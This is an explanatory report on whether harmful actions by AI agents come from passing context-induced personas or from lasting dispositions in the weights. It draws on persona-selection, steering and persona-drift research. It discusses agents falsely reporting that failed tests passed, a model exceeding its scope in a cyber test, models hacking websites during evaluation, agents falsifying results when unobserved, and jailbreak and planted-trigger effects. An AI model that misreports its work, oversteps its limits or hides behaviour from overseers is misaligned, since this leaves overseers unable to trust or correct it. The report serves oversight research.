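# Transient Personas and Standing Dispositions as Sources of Harmful Action by AI Agents

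## How a language model agent comes to act

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can edit files, run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. Agents occasionally take harmful actions, which are actions that damage people or systems or break the limits set by the agents' operators. Sometimes this happens because something the model has read moves it into an unusual character or internal state, which passes when the situation does. The cause can also be a lasting tendency to do harm that the model acquired in training. Following one action from the model's inputs to its effect on the world helps show how either could happen.

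### From text to tool call

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works in a loop. Anthropic says the model evaluates the user's request, calls a tool, receives the result and evaluates again until the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the tools let it search files, edit them and run tests. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a fault in a payment program. The agent opens some files, changes one and runs the program's tests. The tests return "3 failed, 41 passed", and the agent next writes a message to the user.

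Each message a language model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers fixed by training, and they are the same in every conversation with a given model. The context is everything the model reads when it produces its next output: instructions, conversation, tool results and stored notes. In Claude Code, the context includes every message, every file the model has opened, the output of every command, and a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each conversation. Anthropic warns that one debugging session can add tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

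Software splits the context into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, two openly available and often-studied models. Each layer uses its weights to update every token's list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. The model uses the last token's activation in the final layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

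A language model makes a tool call by generating text, just as it does when it replies to a user. When the text follows an agreed format, the program around the model executes it as a command and adds the result to the context. Anything that changes the probability of a false statement to a user can therefore, in principle, also change the probability of a command that deletes a directory.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same weights and context can produce an honest report on one run and a false one on the next. A single act is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities behind it. Changing the context also changes the activations, and so the behaviour, while the weights stay the same.

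That second effect can be very large. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put questions from 44 categories of harm to three open models, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time when asked the questions alone, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time when also instructed to play a character likely to comply. Those instructions came from a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that people write to defeat a model's safety training, so the figures show how much effect a hostile context can have but are weak evidence about ordinary contexts.

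Context can also change behaviour in stranger ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn in a chat. The model produced the closing lines of a data file, of the kind used for programmers' notebooks, instead of a poem, as if the request were a stray string inside that file. This behaviour stems from how such models acquire their abilities.

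### How training produces the Assistant

Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum discussions, adjusting its weights until it predicts well how each text continues. Good prediction requires more than grammar. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence has to take account of what each of them knows and wants. By training on many such texts, the model becomes able to produce the words of very different characters. A character with recognisable traits that the model enacts in its output is called a persona.

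The base model that this stage produces can already work as a crude assistant if someone formats a text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe an early prompt that placed fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request.

Post-training then makes this character the default. Developers train the model further on dialogues, using several methods that Lu and colleagues list: imitation of curated conversations, reinforcement learning with a reward model that stands in for human ratings, and training against a written specification of good conduct. All of them adjust the weights to make helpful and harmless replies more probable in the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model, the view that this stage mostly refines one of the characters the model learned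 in pre-training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the result as still an enacted, human-like persona, but a more tailored one. Anthropic concedes that the Assistant's personality also depends on countless associations in the training data that developers cannot directly control.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some of it happens during post-training, and customers or researchers may do more later. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to every conversation, whereas an instruction in the context affects only that conversation unless someone repeats it. Marks and colleagues suggest guessing the effects of fine-tuning by considering what sort of character would give each training example's output in reply to its input, and expecting the Assistant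 to become more like that character.

There is decent evidence that the stock of characters predates post-training. Lu and colleagues had the post-trained version of Gemma 2 27B answer questions in the voice of hundreds of characters, then ran the same responses through the base version and recorded its activations. The characters differed along nearly the same main dimensions in both versions. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. They measure distance from the default persona along a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

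Still, post-training can leave a preference that shows even when the model is not writing as the Assistant. In another experiment from Marks and colleagues, a user's turn presented two tasks, a harmless arithmetic problem about dice and a request for help in poisoning a city's water, and said a coin flip would decide between them. The text broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", the outcome that selected the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes about even odds.

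It is still unclear how complete the persona account is, as its proponents acknowledge. A post-trained model might also pursue goals that don't belong to any character, and heavier post-training in the future could make models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of the account weakening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression from using the models, not a measurement. I don't think this uncertainty matters much for the subject of this report.

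A tendency in a model's weights persists across contexts, whether or not the model expresses it through a persona, while a state caused by the context ends when that context is removed.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can look for such tendencies and states inside the model because an activation is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but an example with two numbers is enough to show the method.

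The usual first step is to find a direction that stands for some concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose the "desperate" stories average (5, 6) and the stories as a whole average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives a direction of length 1:

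v = (0.6, 0.8)

Projection measures how far an activation extends along this direction. It is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. For a new activation (5, 0) the projection is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.0, and for (4, 7) it is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8.0. The average activation has a projection of 2.8 for all stories and 7.8 for desperate ones. So the text that produced (4, 7) resembles the desperate stories in this respect, unlike the text that produced (5, 0).

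A projection can mislead if the stories share something besides the emotion, such as a setting or a style. Sofroniew and colleagues removed from their vectors the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. They then tried prompts that were nearly identical except for a number, such as the dose of a painkiller a user claims to have taken, and the projections varied with how alarming the number was.

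Even a good reading shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the output, researchers use steering, which means adding or subtracting the direction while the model is running and observing how the output changes. For example, adding 5 × v, which is (3, 4), to the activation (5, 0) gives (8, 4). This raises the activation's projection onto v from 3.0 to 8.0 and leaves its component at right angles to v unchanged.

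Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it chose between pairs of activities, then converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction to the text of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more closely a direction's readings had correlated with the model's preferences, the more steering with that direction tended to shift those preferences (a correlation of 0.85).

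Steering experiments have a weakness as evidence because strong steering can produce activations that ordinary text never would. Lu and colleagues found that answer quality fell at high steering strengths. A successful experiment shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but finding out whether it did so in a particular conversation requires measuring the model's activations along that direction during that conversation.

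Averaging also requires researchers to decide in advance which concept to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list it learns. The training penalises using many directions at once. If the list contained (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network could rebuild (8, 4) as five times the first plus five times the second, without using the third. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.

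Sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually still work on the post-trained models, and Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for their account. They reasonably caution that the features that survive from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, in which case this evidence would make the model look simpler than it is.

### One false report, two agents

Back to the payment program and its three failed tests. This time the agent writes to the user that all 44 tests passed.

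Real coding agents sometimes tell users that work is more complete or better checked than the record supports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for this "overselling" in records of real coding sessions, using one language model as a judge and a second to challenge its verdicts. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection. An agent that reads a failing test and then reports success meets the standard for a severe case, but so does other behavior. In one session, a tool for questioning the user returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent wrote up a list of decisions that the user had never made.

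An average like 1.8% doesn't show how the cases are spread. The agent could oversell in 1.8% of sessions of every kind, or it could never oversell in 94% of sessions and do so 30% of the time in the remaining 6%, perhaps the long and frustrating ones. The two agents below are invented to distinguish these possibilities.

An agent late in a session has spent hours trying to fix a payment fault. Its context contains a dozen failed repairs, the error output from each, and increasingly impatient messages from the user. When the thirteenth repair fails, the agent reports that the tests passed. The same model, given the same fault in a new session, reports failures accurately.

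The low-rate agent reports failed tests as passed in about two sessions out of a hundred, without any such history. The rate varies little whether the job is a payment program, a website or a five-minute correction on the first attempt. Its user sees the same false sentence that the late-session agent wrote.

The sensible response to the late-session agent is for its overseer, the person or team responsible for what it does, to end the session, check the work by running the tests independently, and start again. Anthropic already recommends that Claude Code users clear the session after correcting the same issue more than twice, because the context has filled up with failed approaches. That advice concerns the quality of the work and is not evidence about dishonest reports, but both remedies clear the context. Resuming the old session or carrying a summary of it forward, both of which Claude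 Code allows, could bring back part of what caused the trouble.

Ending the session does not fix the low-rate agent, because the next session runs on the same weights. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 2% rate means about 200 false reports, however promptly someone closes each offending session. The overseer has to withdraw the model, at least from work where nobody checks its reports, until its developer has retrained it and measured the rate again.

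Mistaking either kind of agent for the other does harm. If an overseer withdraws a model because of the late-session agent's report, every user loses a mostly reliable tool, and the replacement may behave no better after twelve failures. If an overseer blames the low-rate agent's report on a bad session and clears the context, the next report will be accurate 98 times in 100, as it would have been anyway, and the overseer will wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

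## What makes a source of harmful action transient or standing

Every act depends on both the agent's weights and its context, so attributing acts to one or the other can't distinguish the late-session agent from the low-rate agent. Even the late-session agent's false report depended on its training, since a different model might have reported the failed tests accurately after the same twelve failed repairs.

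Let p(harm | c, w) be the chance that a run includes a harmful action when a model with weights w starts from context c. Suppose this chance is 0.1% in short sessions and 1% in long ones for the old version of a model, and 0.1% and 50% for the new version. A long session adds 0.9 percentage points to the old version's chance and 49.9 to the new version's, so the effect of a long session depends on the weights. This means no calculation can split the 50% into one part due to the weights and another due to the session. An overseer can still measure how the chance changes when only the context or only the weights change, and the definitions rest on these comparisons.

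A standing disposition is a tendency in the weights that shows across many unrelated contexts. The probability of harmful action given context c and weights w, p(harm | c, w), is above a baseline in most contexts the agent meets in ordinary use. The baseline could be the rate of harmful action by an earlier version the overseer trusts, on the same tasks, or a limit the overseer chooses.

A transient state is a persona or internal condition that part of the present context brings on and that ends when that part is removed. Call that part x. For the late-session agent, x is the record of twelve failures together with the user's impatient messages. Adding x raises the chance of harm from p(harm | c, w) to p(harm | c + x, w), and deleting it returns the chance to p(harm | c, w). Complete deletion must have this effect because running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so c and w are the same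 as before x was added. The chance can stay higher if part of x survives outside the conversation, for example in a note that the agent will read next time.

A conditional disposition is a tendency in the weights that shows only when a particular kind of input is present, such as a phrase that someone has planted in the training data. Its probabilities look just like those of a transient state, with harmful action likely when the input is present and unlikely when it is absent. But the disposition remains in the weights even while the model is idle, whereas a transient state exists only within a single run. One false report can therefore come from a transient state that the model entered because of a conditional disposition.

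### Two models with the same average

Two models can have the same average rate of harmful action but differ greatly in how their behavior depends on context. Suppose model A takes a harmful action in 0.1% of runs, whatever the context. Model B does so in 50% of runs that start from one particular context, which makes up 0.2% of its traffic, and never otherwise. Model B's average is also 0.1%, because half of 0.2% is 0.1%.

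| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in the rare context | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of harm everywhere else | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average over all traffic | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that 1,000 random runs include at least one harm | 63% | 63% |
| The same, if the test set lacks the rare context | 63% | 0% |
| Expected harms in 20 replays of an incident | 0.02 | 10 |
| Average if the rare context grows to 10% of traffic | 0.1% | 5% |

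The chance that all 1,000 runs go well is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one harm. An overseer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm would need about 3,000 random runs of either model. For Model B, those runs have to come from real traffic, because if the people who write the tests never think of the rare context, even a million test runs would not reveal the harm.

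Replaying the incident is a quick way to tell the models apart. Over twenty replays of its incident, Model B has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing no harm, while Model A has a 98% chance. Model B's average rate of harm also depends more on how people use it. If customers start giving it the rare kind of job fifty times as often, that rate rises fifty-fold without any change to the weights. If an operator starts 100 copies from the rare context at once, about 50 of them will do harm.

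Harm can vary between models, between the contexts given to one model, and between repeated samples from one context. The law of total variance separates the last two. Suppose each run scores 1 if it includes a harmful action and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability of a harmful action in a given context. The total variance of the scores is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variation between samples, plus the variance of p across contexts. Both models have a total variance of 0.000999. For Model A, all of it is between samples, while for Model B, 0.0005 is between samples and 0.000499 is between contexts. The two models have the same average score, so comparing averages would not show this difference.

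Variation between samples can be large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. A tester who had run the challenge once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. The result doesn't establish whether the model has a standing disposition, because that depends on how often it acts this way in other contexts.

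Test sets often leave out contexts that take a long time to build up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that short benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only with long-term goals, repeated interactions, conflicting instructions or tools. An evaluation made up of single questions would probably find no harmful behaviour in the late-session agent.

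### Triggers and masks

Philosophers usually introduce dispositions with the example of a fragile glass. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The blow is the trigger and the breaking is the manifestation. On the same account, an agent is disposed to lie about its work if it would lie when a session went badly enough.

A glass with packing inside it is a counterexample to this account. Mark Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, pointed out that such a glass survives being struck but is still fragile, because the packing only masks the fragility. Agents often operate under restrictions that can mask a disposition in the same way. A permission system that blocks destructive commands, for example, can reduce the rate of harm to zero without changing the agent's weights. An overseer who tests the agent only under those restrictions learns how it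 behaves with them in place, and may be surprised by what it does once they are removed.

*Dispositions and Conditionals* (C. B. Martin, 1994) describes a more troublesome case. A dead wire is attached to a device that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes it live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, yet the untouched wire is dead. Such devices, which philosophers call finks, alter the object itself at the moment of the trigger. Today's agents are mostly free of finks because reading a context doesn't alter the weights, but a system that kept training while in use could have them. If a model without finks has a harmful disposition but behaves well when it meets the trigger, the reason is either a mask or chance.

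David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, proposed that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs. This account suits a language model, which samples its words at random. It also explains why the definition of a standing disposition mentions ordinary contexts. Any glass will break under a steamroller, and the hostile instructions that Lu and colleagues used drew harmful answers from well-behaved models most of the time. If one such context were enough, every model would have a disposition to do harm and the term would be useless. The suitable proportion is a matter of choice and ought to depend on the stakes. A rate of 0.1% might be tolerable for tactless messages but not for deleted databases.

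A model's surroundings also affect whether its actions do harm. Jennifer McKitrick (2003), in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions*, noted that a key loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, although nothing happens to the key. Similarly, a model that writes a deletion command is dangerous only if the surrounding program has permission to delete files. A rate of harmful action therefore applies to a model with particular tools, and an overseer who compares two models has to give them the same tools.

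### People and situations

Psychologists argued over a similar problem in people for much of the twentieth century. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on traits such as honesty and aggression and found that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. Some readers concluded that situations explain behaviour and that traits are mostly impressions formed by observers.

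Averaging behaviour over many situations partly resolves this. Suppose a person's behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.3. The average over ten situations then correlates with the average over another ten at (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3), which is 0.81. So stable differences between people can exist even when a single act predicts very little. The low-rate agent is an example, since its tendency doesn't show in most sessions but becomes obvious over ten thousand of them.

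Mischel later gave a different answer, which fits Model B better. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), which he wrote with Yuichi Shoda, draws on records of how often children at a summer camp became verbally aggressive in several kinds of situation, such as a friendly approach from another child or a warning from an adult. Of two children with similar overall rates, one might lash out mainly at adults who gave warnings and the other mainly at children who tried to be friendly. These patterns were fairly stable over the summer. Mischel and Shoda described personality as a set of such if-then patterns, such as being aggressive if warned but calm if approached. Their description therefore included the variation between situations that had looked like evidence against personality.

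William Fleeson (2001) reconciled stable traits with varying behavior by treating a trait as a distribution of states. In the studies he reported in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, people recorded their behavior several times a day for two to three weeks. A typical person showed nearly every level of every trait in that time, acting quite extraverted one hour and quite introverted another. But each person's average was almost perfectly stable, and the amount their behavior varied was also stable.

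For a model, Fleeson's approach suggests reporting the distribution of p(harm | c, w) over contexts as well as its average. Model A's probability of harm is 0.1% in every context, while Model B's is zero in nearly all contexts and 50% in a small fraction of them. Mischel and Shoda's approach suggests also identifying the contexts in that small fraction, which an overseer must know to keep the model away from them.

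The comparison with people has limits, one of which helps the overseer. A psychologist can't put a child through the same quarrel twenty times with no memory of the earlier ones, so it is hard to separate variation between situations from variation within one situation. An overseer who has saved the context and still has the weights can repeat a situation in this way with a language model. But a person usually remains recognisably the same person through a bad afternoon, and it is less clear that a language model does, because a change of context can replace the character that is speaking.

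### Role-play, concealment and reliable drift

Some cases are hard to fit to the definitions. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a villain threatens a witness, and the model writes it. The villain is a persona brought on by the context, so this is a transient state. Writing the scene isn't a harmful action, because the user asked for it and the threats aren't addressed to anyone real. If the model also has tools and deletes the user's files while still writing as the villain, the state has become a source of harmful action. Telling the model to stop playing the villain leaves the scene in its context, so whether that instruction restores the usual behaviour has to be tested.

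Whether bad behaviour was requested also matters in training. As an analogy, Marks and colleagues compare praising a child who bullies with praising a child who plays a bully in a school play. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it harmful in unrelated ways, but that this wider harm does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. Requested bad behaviour gives an overseer reading a transcript only weak evidence of a bad character, and training a model on it also seems less likely to give the model one.

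A tendency that a model hides under supervision is harder to classify. Imagine an agent that falsifies results in 20% of runs when nothing in its context suggests an observer, and never when something does. Adding a line about an audit brings the rate to zero, and deleting the line restores it. That comparison alone might suggest a passing effect of context, although the agent falsifies results in work on payment programs, websites and spreadsheets alike, which share only the apparent absence of an observer. If most ordinary use is unobserved, the agent has a standing disposition, and supervision masks it as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The contexts that count as ordinary must therefore come from real use, since test contexts may be the ones that mask the tendency.

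A model that reliably drifts in long chats has both a standing feature and a transient one. Suppose that 80% of long, emotional conversations move it into an unusual persona, and that the persona takes a harmful action 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the default. The chance of harm in such a conversation is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 4%. The persona is transient because it ends when a new conversation starts. The tendency to enter it is standing because it comes from the weights, which are the same for every user, and only changing the model or the permitted length of conversations will lower the 80% rate. It is more useful to describe this tendency and the persona's behaviour separately than to label the model "transient" or "standing", because the two have different rates and remedies.

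### Network, Assistant or current persona

So far this section has treated dispositions as properties of the weights. But if a language model enacts characters, a tendency might belong to the character that is speaking, to the default Assistant, or to the network that produces both. A villain's cruelty should disappear when the model stops playing the villain. If training has made the Assistant dishonest, the dishonesty should appear wherever the model speaks as the Assistant, and might disappear when the model plays someone honest. A tendency of the network could persist through any change of character.

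The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives the Assistant most of the weight. In their statement of it, pre-training teaches the network a probability distribution over characters. Post-training treats each example as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. A distribution is still there at the end, so the context of a conversation goes on shifting it. In symbols, with k standing for a persona:

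p(harm | c, w) = the sum over all k of p(k | c, w) × p(harm | k, c, w)

An example with two personas shows how context and training each affect the total chance of harm. The standard Assistant does harm 0.1% of the time, and a reckless character does harm 50% of the time. The odds of the reckless character start at 1 to 999, so the total chance of harm is about 0.15%. Someone then adds ten examples of the Assistant agreeing to reckless requests to the context, each twice as likely to come from the reckless character as from the standard one. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally probable and raises the chance of harm to about 25%. Deleting the examples restores the original odds. Fine-tuning could raise the starting odds to even in a similar way, which would make the chance of harm about 25% in every conversation. The two cases would look the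 same within a single run, with the same character and the same chance of harm.

Marks and colleagues point to research by Chen and colleagues (2025) that is consistent with this view. A model's activations along directions that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy change with training data, instructions and examples in the context. If so, a high reading along one of these directions during a run identifies the character but not what selected it.

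The other evidence is mostly about odd generalisation. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the murderous one of the first when told that the year was 1984. Nothing in that training rewarded murderousness. The model had apparently learned a character whose history makes the date matter. This is worrying for overseers because a model can acquire a conditional disposition without anyone having trained the condition.

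A different group trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German, without showing it any replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German. Other behaviour looks borrowed from fiction. When the Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The researchers find it very implausible that post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips.

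This is decent evidence that personas explain much of the models' behaviour, but weaker evidence that they explain all of it, because the theory can easily be made to fit awkward results. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself, which no ordinary character would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt by the network to portray a consistent Assistant, as an actor might fail when given contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that seems unlike a person's.

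There are several rival views of where an AI agent's goals reside. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters in it. The "router" view falls between these two, with a simple learned mechanism that picks which character appears. A router that switched characters until the user became more engaged would pursue engagement even if no character cared about it.

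A model could deceive users without portraying a dishonest character. In one example, a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray Alice as lying, or it might switch to Bob, who is telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is deceived either way, but a search for signs of a dishonest character would find them only in the first case. In the second, the disposition to deceive is part of how the network chooses characters.

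A standing tendency toward harm can also lie in the kind of story the network produces. The network might continue a conversation as a story in which a helpful assistant is slowly corrupted. Early in the conversation, the Assistant would have no bad intentions to detect, because the corruption comes later in the plot. The harmful behavior would look like a transient state brought on by a long conversation, but the tendency to continue conversations this way would be in the network's weights.

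Marks and colleagues offer two reasons to expect characters to explain most goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may add little new, and reusing an existing character is an easy way for a network to meet its training targets. But they also note that networks can learn goal-directed play from scratch, as chess programs have, and cite work that found a few features (under 1% in one study) only in post-trained models. In Qureshi's summary of a recorded conversation, Owain Evans, who studies emergent misalignment, guesses that most sophisticated agency in models works through personas. He names reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, as a possible exception. A drive to do this may be partly separate from the Assistant's character.

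At least some tendencies extend beyond the Assistant, as in the coin-flip experiment. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, it also changed the subject every time, even though the text was not formatted as a conversation and no Assistant appeared in it. If training can spread a harmless tendency that widely, it can presumably spread a harmful one. It is therefore safest to attribute standing and conditional dispositions to the weights and to treat the persona as one route by which they lead to action. An overseer can withdraw or retrain the weights, and both steps make sense whichever picture of the network is right.

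### Misalignment as a property of a computation

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, not as a property of the model or persona. A computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. Second, it influences the output or plausibly could. The blogger thezvi quotes and largely welcomes the report's definitions in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

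This definition differs from one based on harmful action. A model that schemes while producing a harmless-looking answer counts as misaligned although it has damaged nothing, while an agent that deletes the wrong directory by honest mistake has taken a harmful action without any misaligned computation. As thezvi reports, Nate Soares objected that carelessness can lead to misalignment later, for example when an agent is sloppy about starting other agents. An overseer responsible for damage has to care about both misalignment and mistakes, and the rate p(harm | c, w) includes harm from both.

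Tying misalignment to a context is useful because the same model can perform a misaligned computation in one conversation and none in the next. This doesn't indicate how often misalignment will occur, so Anthropic also distinguishes misalignment by the range of inputs that produce it. In thezvi's paraphrase, pervasive misalignment occurs over a wide range of inputs and should show up during training or evaluation, while context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that testing could plausibly miss it. A heading in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already refers to "limited context-dependent misalignment".

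Pervasive misalignment corresponds roughly to a standing disposition. Context-dependent misalignment includes both conditional dispositions, such as one triggered by a planted phrase, and transient states that arise in unusual contexts, such as after repeated failed repairs. Grouping these together may not matter for estimating risk, because Anthropic multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by its expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and this calculation works the same way whatever the cause. The difference matters more to an overseer deciding whether to start a new session or replace the model.

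The August edition treats pervasive misalignment of a severe and so far unknown kind as very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among the limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The confidence should differ because a test set without the right context cannot catch misalignment like Model B's. thezvi doubts that the division is a natural one, since the special context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or a situation in which it has a lot to gain, and neither would be narrow in a reassuring sense. The objection is a good one because the definition combines how broad the misalignment is in ordinary use with how much of it testers see, and these differ widely for an agent that falsifies results when unobserved.

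Conversely, broad harm can be hard to detect. Model A's harm extends to every kind of input, yet a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Anthropic can run far more tests, but someone then has to notice the result. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found the incidents only in a later review of its records, after events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

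## Persona drift during a conversation

A model can move away from its default Assistant persona during a long conversation, even when nobody is trying to change it. Researchers call this persona drift. Lu and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of it, measuring the drift along the Assistant Axis.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts, oracles and a hive. They used a language model to help write five instructions for playing each character and a single list of 240 questions for all of them, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B each answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per character from each model.

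Another language model judged how fully each answer played the part, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it at all. For each role, they then averaged the activations in a middle layer, separately for answers in which the model fully became the character and answers in which it still called itself an AI. They call each average a role vector, and each model had between 377 and 463 of them.

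The default Assistant got the same treatment, with 1,200 answers given under neutral instructions or none. The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages, much like the emotion directions described earlier:

axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played role vectors)

The higher a reply's projection on this axis, the more it resembles the default Assistant rather than the average of the other personas.

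Subtracting any two different averages gives a direction, so the researchers checked whether the Assistant Axis matches a major way in which the models' character vectors vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without identifying the Assistant's vector. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to characters like reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end, but well inside the range on the other directions. The Assistant Axis pointed in much the same direction as this main one, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

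Steering gave more direct evidence. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it talked about praying to the god of the code. The other models also became more likely to take on new identities, though Gemma rarely claimed to be human.

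The axis describes only part of what a model is doing. All the persona directions together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary Assistant replies, and Lu and colleagues suspect that most of the rest reflects what the replies say and how they are worded. They also doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the Assistant.

### Which conversations move the model

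To observe drift, the researchers had other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users and gave each user 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each. They used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to play the users so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's habits. The model under study had no system prompt. For each turn, they averaged the activations of its replies across conversations and projected the average onto the axis.

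The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the projection fell substantially as the conversation went on. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the lowest projections. These messages pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience was like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions came before the highest projections.

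People checked that the transcripts seemed natural, but no person acted as a user, and a real person in distress may write quite differently from GPT-5 imitating one. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before replying. So, at least for newer models, the ordering of the four domains is probably a more reliable guide than the amount of drift in any of them.

### Accumulation or a response to the latest message

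A model could end up far from the Assistant persona only because it is responding to the user's latest message and the messages have become more unusual. The word "drift" suggests a different process, in which the model moves a little further from the Assistant as the conversation goes on.

Suppose a model starts with a projection of 10. If the effects of messages accumulate and each emotional disclosure lowers the projection by 2, three disclosures lower it to 4, and a coding question that has no effect leaves it there. If only the latest message matters, the first disclosure might lower the projection to 4, the next two would keep it there, and the coding question would return it to 10.

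Lu and colleagues tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the model's next reply falls on the axis. For each target model, they used a small model to turn 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning, then fitted a linear regression from these vectors to the reply's position. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

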